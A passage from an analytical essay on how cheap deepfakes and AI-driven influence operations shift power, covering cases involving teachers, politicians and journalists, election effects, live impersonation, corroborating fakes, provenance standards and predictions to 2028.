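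Some whistleblowers can get around the problem by giving a reporter the original device, finding a second witness, or handing over documents that support the recording. A hospital accountant can probably do this, but a pupil whose teacher insulted her when nobody else was in the room can't. Cheap fakes have made her less powerful, even though she could now make one herself for a few dollars.

### The same fake of a president, a principal and a pupil

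Much depends on the target. Suppose someone anonymously posts the same 40-second recording three times, with a different voice each time. In each version, the speaker seems to be talking privately to a friend and uses a racist slur about some of the children at a school. The voices are those of a head of state, the school's principal and a 16-year-old pupil there, none of whom said any of it.

| | Head of state | Principal | Pupil |
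|---|---|---|---|
| First reaction | Press office denies it within the hour | District puts her on leave | School questions her and may suspend her |
| Who checks the recording | Journalists in many countries, government experts | Union, then police | Perhaps a deputy head with a free website |
| What most listeners thought of the speaker before | Strong opinions | Nothing | Nothing, except for those who know her |
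| Who could remove the speaker | Voters or the legislature | Her employer | Her school |
| Likely result after a year | An old controversy | Cleared, but working elsewhere | Cleared, but at another school or short of friends |

A fake recording would hurt a head of state least, because most people would judge it by what they already thought of the speaker. Something similar happened with General al-Burhan, Sudan's army chief and de facto ruler. In March 2024 Jonny Gould, an Israeli news presenter, shared a recording on X that seemed to show al-Burhan ordering soldiers to occupy civilians' homes. Investigators found that it was AI-generated. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), which analysed comments on the post, found that only 10.3% mentioned AI. Those who distrusted the recording mostly did so because it clashed with their politics, and some who believed it interpreted it differently.

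A fake could still seriously harm a head of state in a country close to civil war or on the day before an election. But most leaders would survive it, and some would benefit, because they could cite it to cast doubt on the next genuine recording.

The principal would lose the most relative to her power. Strangers would demand that she be fired, but she isn't prominent enough for reporters around the world to check the evidence that evening. Her employer also has a duty to act before it knows the truth.

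The pupil might suffer as badly as the principal. Her classmates could shun her for the rest of the year, and a school that suspends her too quickly could hurt her exam results. The recording would probably spread less widely, because fewer strangers care what a 16-year-old says. She would have no union and little money for experts, although her parents might fight for her.

Fame would give the pupil more protection. *Deep Fakes* opens with the example of Emma González, who survived the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, and became a leading gun control campaigner. A magazine video showed González ripping up a shooting target. Somebody altered a picture from it so that González seemed to be ripping up the US Constitution, and the actor Adam Baldwin helped spread the fake video to a quarter of a million followers. Journalists exposed it quickly because the original was easy to find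 and the debate had national attention. González had as little institutional power as other pupils, but that attention provided protection similar to a politician's.

Only the recording of the principal would clearly shift power from someone in authority to someone with less of it. The fake of the head of state would leave the balance of power roughly unchanged, and the fake of the pupil would harm someone who had no authority.

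### Where the argument holds

The argument holds best for principals, teachers and appointed officials, whose employers can remove them quickly and whose voices and faces are easy to find. Anonymous people and pupils can now harm them in ways that required skill or luck before 2023. These attackers can sometimes force one of them out permanently, but they have not gained control over how schools or government offices run. The harm is greatest where the maker is hardest to identify, so the argument is weaker in a small school than in a city where most people are strangers.

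The argument is only partly right for women in these jobs. A sexual fake weakens a teacher's authority over the pupil who made it, but he also benefits from the inequality between men and women outside the school, so it would be misleading to call this a shift of power to the powerless.

Cheap fabrication mostly doesn't shift power from national politicians to people who answer to no one. National politicians have press offices, parties and loyal supporters, and they can use AI advertisements themselves or benefit from the liar's dividend by dismissing real evidence as fake. Sexual fakes of women in national politics are an exception, because a press office can't make thousands of strangers forget a picture. But even these women usually keep their seats, and the people who make the fakes get no say in how they vote.

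For journalists, the answer depends on who makes or spreads the fake. A lone man who makes a sexual deepfake of a television presenter fits the argument that power shifts to people who answer to no one. When a ruling party's supporters spread a fake of a reporter who investigates that party, they help the party escape scrutiny, which adds to the power it already has.

The argument applies to election workers in theory, but so far ordinary threats have endangered them far more than deepfakes made by private citizens.

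## What more capable tools would change

If easily made fakes mainly endanger people whose employers can quickly remove them from their jobs, better tools should produce more cases like Eric Eiswert's and have little effect on national elections. The prediction about elections already has some support from 2024, when many people expected fakes to have a large effect.

### The first AI election

Before the 2024 US presidential election, intelligence officials warned that easy access to AI would bring a flood of political deepfakes. Six weeks before the vote, more than half of Americans were extremely or very concerned that AI would be used to mislead people, according to Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*. Hany Farid feared that a "bombshell" fake would appear within a day of the election (Michigan Public, 2024). Sixteen states passed laws on AI in campaigns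 (Tuquero, 2024, *'Not the AI election'*).

The expected flood of AI-generated election content did not come in 2024. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found only 27 pieces of AI-generated content that went viral during that year's European elections, and almost no evidence that AI affected the results, according to Vice's *Did AI deepfakes change the 2024 US election* (2024). OpenAI shut down more than 20 influence operations aimed at elections, but none had gained much traction, according to Tech Brew's *What happened to the AI election* (2024). *Don't Panic Yet* concluded that traditional sources of influence had mattered far more than AI.

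The forecast that deepfakes would sway voters failed in 2024 and again in 2026, when the tools were much better, so the crudeness of the earlier fakes may not fully explain the first failure. Thessalia Merivaki, who studies elections, told Capital News Service (2026) that the 2024 fakes had been easy to detect and that this was no longer true. Spending on AI advertisements was also far higher than in 2024, and the Wesleyan Media Project called its estimate of $137 million "almost certainly" too low, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (2026). But Javaid reported that the advertisements did not sway voters, and James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won. His race alone proves little, since a fake can lose a candidate votes without losing him the seat.

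The forecasters focused mostly on presidents and voters. The Pikesville recording appeared in January 2024, the same month as the fake Biden call. It did more lasting damage to its target than any fake of a presidential candidate did that year.

### Video from a single photograph

Free software can already animate a single photograph, as the videos of Anna Voyce showed. Loreben Tuquero of the fact-checking site PolitiFact told Capital News Service that AI-generated videos were still usually about eight seconds long in the first half of 2026, which made short length a useful clue that a video might be fake. That clue will disappear as tools make longer videos.

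More capable tools would need less source material. Few viewers know a temporary ballot counter's voice, so most would not notice if a video made from her photograph gave her the wrong one. Voyce's precaution of taking staff pictures off the school website will help less and less, because pupils can photograph staff themselves.

Better video probably won't make false accusations much more believable, since the experiment on Senator Warren found video no more deceptive than text or audio. It may do more to help people who falsely deny what they said or did. Schiff and colleagues found such denials less effective against video than against text, and that difference should shrink as people learn how easily anyone can make a video.

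### Live impersonation

Someone who doubts a recording can phone the speaker and ask about it. Live impersonation weakens that safeguard, because the voice that answers may be fake too.

In September 2024, a caller using software that changes a person's face and voice during a video call at first fooled US senator Ben Cardin, then chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The caller looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, who had recently left office as Ukraine's foreign minister. Cardin grew suspicious of the questions and ended the call.

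Written impersonation has gone further. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operation the company linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. Its operators had an AI agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style, and hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not notice the impersonation. The method relies on a large body of public writing, which few teachers have, so it works best against people who write in public for a living, such as journalists.

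Some impersonators succeed without any of this. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that Russian operatives said they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a divisive wartime nationalist. A Peruvian outlet confirmed that at least one school held such an event. A phone call to the real authority would have exposed the impersonation.

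Live impersonation could lead an honest witness to report something that never happened. Suppose a parent gets a video call from someone who looks like the principal and insults her child. She can truthfully swear to what she saw, and her account would satisfy a district that sensibly asks for a witness as well as a recording. The principal would then depend on call records showing that the call came from another account.

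### Fakes that support each other

People often check a doubtful claim by looking for a second source. One person can now make the second source too, and the third.

Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and gave them supporting backgrounds. One of them, "Michael Harrison", had a professional biography and accounts on Medium, X and Facebook, so an editor who looked him up would have found earlier articles and consistent profiles, as Mina (2026) explains in *Iran's Borrowed Faces*. According to NPR, OpenAI found that operations aimed at getting stories into established outlets seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts.

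That is a change from May 2024, when OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo said AI did not help such operations with their main problem, distribution (Michigan Public, 2024). Text good enough to get past an editor solves part of that problem, because the outlet already has readers.

However, the supporting profiles may have mattered less than they seem. David Adlerstein, who publishes the *Port St. Joe Star*, a weekly newspaper in Florida, printed a column by the invented "Ervin B. Hoskins" without checking who he was. The column came through PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied the paper for years and that Adlerstein trusted. Forgers who wrote well enough could have exploited that trust before AI.

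Other operations have combined several kinds of fakes. An Istanbul technology company sold a service for manipulating Malaysian politics that included about a thousand fake X accounts, a fake news site and invented dossiers accusing an opposition politician, according to Anthropic. A think tank at the centre of a Russian operation listed Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama as contributors, along with experts who had died before it was founded, Fortune (2026) reported. One living author learned that her name was on the think tank's site when a reporter contacted her. The site kept naming UNICEF as a partner after UNICEF denied the partnership, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*.

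When one person can quickly fake several pieces of evidence, investigators learn less from evidence that agrees. Suppose an investigator thinks an anonymous accusation against a principal is 10% likely to be true, then receives a recording, an email and a written statement from a former colleague, all supporting it. Suppose also that each is four times as likely to turn up if the accusation is true as if it is false. If they come from three unconnected people, the odds rise from 1:9 to 64:9, a probability of about 88%. If one person could have made all three in an afternoon, together they count for no more than one of them, and the odds rise only to 4:9, or about 31%.

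She should therefore count the people she can trace, not the documents. That is much easier in a school, where she can ask a colleague for the former colleague's phone number, than in a newsroom with sources abroad. Sets of matching fakes will probably work against journalists and national politicians before they work against teachers.

### Campaigns that run by themselves

The anonymous account at Thomas Michael's school lasted because a pupil kept reopening it. Software agents, AI programs that carry out a long series of steps without further instructions, can do that sort of work.

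According to Anthropic, a man in Bangladesh wrote a program that made its AI model, Claude, invent news favouring the Awami League, which lost power in 2024. Other software turned the stories into videos and scheduled them on YouTube weeks ahead. He used 29 accounts and produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories. In the United States, a site called The Wire by Acutus published 94 articles using software that drafted and reviewed the stories and sent bots under false names to ask real people for quotes, according to Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists*. One person the bots approached became suspicious because the questions were loaded and the only interview on offer was in writing.

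So far these campaigns have been much better at producing material than at finding readers. A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites that published at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, and most of those that Anthropic examined drew hardly any response. The six-level Breakout Scale measures how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. Anthropic put the French network on the second level and the Bangladeshi one on the third, and OpenAI put the Russian think tank at the low end of the third.

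These operators served governments, parties or paying clients, and there seems to be no documented case of a pupil using an agent this way against a teacher. If pupils start, agents will change how long the harassment lasts more than how many people see it. A pupil who sets up a campaign while angry about a detention may calm down within a day, but the agent would keep posting until he remembered to stop it. Even if each post reached only 30 people at the school, the teacher would face a new one every morning.

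Agents also affect attribution. OpenAI and Anthropic caught these operators partly because they used the companies' own services, which keep records. A model run on the user's own computer leaves no such records. A Chinese police operation against government critics already used locally run models, although it also used hundreds of people and thousands of fake accounts, according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026).

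### Predictions

The table gives predictions for the end of 2028.

| Change | Prediction | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Video from one photograph | More framing fakes show people with no public recordings, such as classroom assistants | Nearly all new targets still have recordings online |
| Same change, effect on liars | A repeat of the 2022 experiment finds that false denials work about as well against video as against text | Video is still much harder to explain away |
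| Live impersonation | A school or election office suspends somebody because of an honest witness to a faked call | Nearly all faked calls still serve fraud or espionage |
| Fakes that support each other | They damage several journalists or politicians before they cost any teacher a job | School staff are the first to lose jobs to them |
| Automated campaigns | The number of fakes per target grows much faster than the number of views per fake | Lone users regularly reach the national press without an amplifier |
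| All four | No good study finds that a deepfake decided a national election | One does |

The prediction about live impersonation is the least certain because, although one case would make it true, there may be no way to show that the call was faked.

### Distrust

Several things could slow these changes. First, audiences may stop believing clips without a clear source. More than half of Americans told the Pew Research Center in September 2025 that they were not confident they could detect AI-generated content, according to Capital News Service. If fewer people believe a fake made to frame someone, it is less useful to its maker.

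But people do not apply their doubts evenly. Those who doubted the fake recording of General al-Burhan, for example, mostly did so because of their politics. Tech Brew reported that people increasingly dismissed real photographs as AI-generated during the 2024 campaign. People also asked whether George Freeman's honest denial was fake.

General distrust of recordings helps the guilty, who can dismiss real evidence as fake, an effect known as the liar's dividend. A school board that ignored every anonymous clip would have spared Eiswert, but it would also ignore a genuine recording from a secretary who is afraid of her boss. Distrust also doesn't help a teacher depicted in a sexual deepfake.

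### Records of origin

A record of origin attached to genuine media would let people trust some recordings without trusting them all. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which technology and media companies founded in 2021. A camera or program that follows the standard attaches a signed record of what made the file, and editing software adds each change to the record. If someone alters the file without updating the record, the signature no longer matches.

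In 2023 Leica sold the first camera that can attach a signed record of origin to its photographs. In 2025 Google's Pixel 10 phones began attaching such records to every photograph by default. But most phones in use do not do this, and Google's feature started with photographs, while a secret recording of a principal is usually only audio.

Many platforms also remove the records or do not show them to viewers. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with such a record to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told viewers it was AI-generated, in the video's description. California's labelling law has a similar problem, because most chatbots do not look for the labels.

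Even a perfect digital signature proves only that a particular device made the file. Someone can use a camera that signs its recordings to film a deepfake playing on a screen. A missing signature doesn't yet prove that a recording is fake, since most genuine recordings lack one.

### Faster procedures

Institutions could also reduce the harm by checking suspected fakes faster. Carmel's school district established within three days that the videos of John Piscitella were fake, and federal agencies did the same for the Bucks County ballot video in one day. But those fakes were fairly easy to disprove. The Pikesville fake was harder to disprove, and doing so took 99 days.

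Many institutions still tighten their rules only after being fooled by a fake. PeaceVoice tightened its rules on AI-generated submissions after OpenAI exposed "Hoskins", according to Mina. The Middle East Monitor took down the invented writers' pages after publishing at least 21 of their articles.

Election offices may have become slower. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that, days before the 2026 midterms, researchers at a meeting in Washington described a large communication gap between AI companies and election officials. Many officials had no access to useful AI tools, and some who did lacked the time or skill to use them. DiMolfetta found that federal cooperation with the states and industry was weakening at the same time.

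The cheapest improvements don't need AI. A school that always phones a known number before acting on an unusual instruction is safe from most impersonators, including those on live calls. A district that decides in advance what to say when it puts someone on leave is less likely to call a recording "disturbing" before anyone has checked whether it is real.

### A few bad years or a lasting loss

There may be a few bad years, after which people treat a recording of unknown origin much as they treat an unsigned letter. The Parnell case supports this. Tracing a signature was easy in 1887, yet courts and newspapers still use letters as evidence because they can ask who kept a letter and how it reached them, which the manager of *The Times* admitted he had never done in that case.

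This outcome requires that employers wait for the answer, that some evidence, such as phone records, stays hard to fake, and that the people accused can recover in the meantime. The first condition is the least likely to hold, because paid leave looks safe to a superintendent.

The other outcome is that recordings no longer hold anyone to account. A letter can still serve as evidence even though letters can be forged, because the person holding it can usually explain where it came from. Somebody who secretly records her boss often can't do that safely. This outcome could occur if forgers stay ahead of verification, people who make genuine recordings cannot prove where their files came from without exposing themselves, and institutions respond by ignoring anonymous evidence. Officials who misbehave would then have less to fear, and power would shift towards people in authority, the opposite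 of what people who worry about easily made fakes expect.

Both outcomes could happen, in different places. National politics seems to have adjusted to fakes already, at least where votes are concerned, and courts and large employers have investigators who can trace a file. The lasting loss is more likely for people whose only evidence is a recording, such as a pupil whose teacher insulted her in private. Neither outcome would help the targets of sexual deepfakes.

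### Signs to measure

A few measurements could show which outcome is arriving.

| Sign | Known in 2026 | If people adjust | If the loss lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from first post to public clearance | About 3 days at Carmel, 99 at Pikesville | Falls | Rises, or more cases never close |
| Share of makers identified | 5 of 7 school cases and 2 of 9 others in the news | Steady or rising | Falls |
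| Targets who resign or move within a year | No regular count | Falls | Stays high |
| Insurance and union claims over fakes | No regular count | Rise, then fall | Keep rising |
| Complaints upheld mainly on a recording | No regular count | Steady | Falls |

Leaving out open cases makes it look as if accused teachers are cleared faster than they are. Suppose a union follows ten accused teachers. Six are cleared after 2, 3, 5, 10, 30 and 60 days, and the other four are still waiting after 100. The median time to clearance is 7.5 days for the six who were cleared, but 45 days for all ten.

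Estimates of the share of deepfake makers who are identified should use complaints to schools and police rather than news reports, because solved cases are more likely to reach the news. Unions and insurers could supply much of the other data. When a teacher asks her union for a lawyer, or a district files an insurance claim for the cost of an investigation, that creates a dated record even if the case never becomes public. But these requests and claims can come months after the fake, and they miss people without a union or an insurance policy.

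The last sign in the table, a fall in the share of complaints upheld, matters most for whistleblowers. It is also the hardest to interpret, because it could mean that more of the recordings are fake. Districts could compare the share upheld among complaints that rest on a recording alone with the share among those that also have a witness the investigator has met. If both shares fall, false complaints of every kind have probably become more common. If only the share for recording-only complaints falls, investigators are either receiving more fakes or rejecting real recordings, and a forensic check of a random sample of the rejected files would help to show which.
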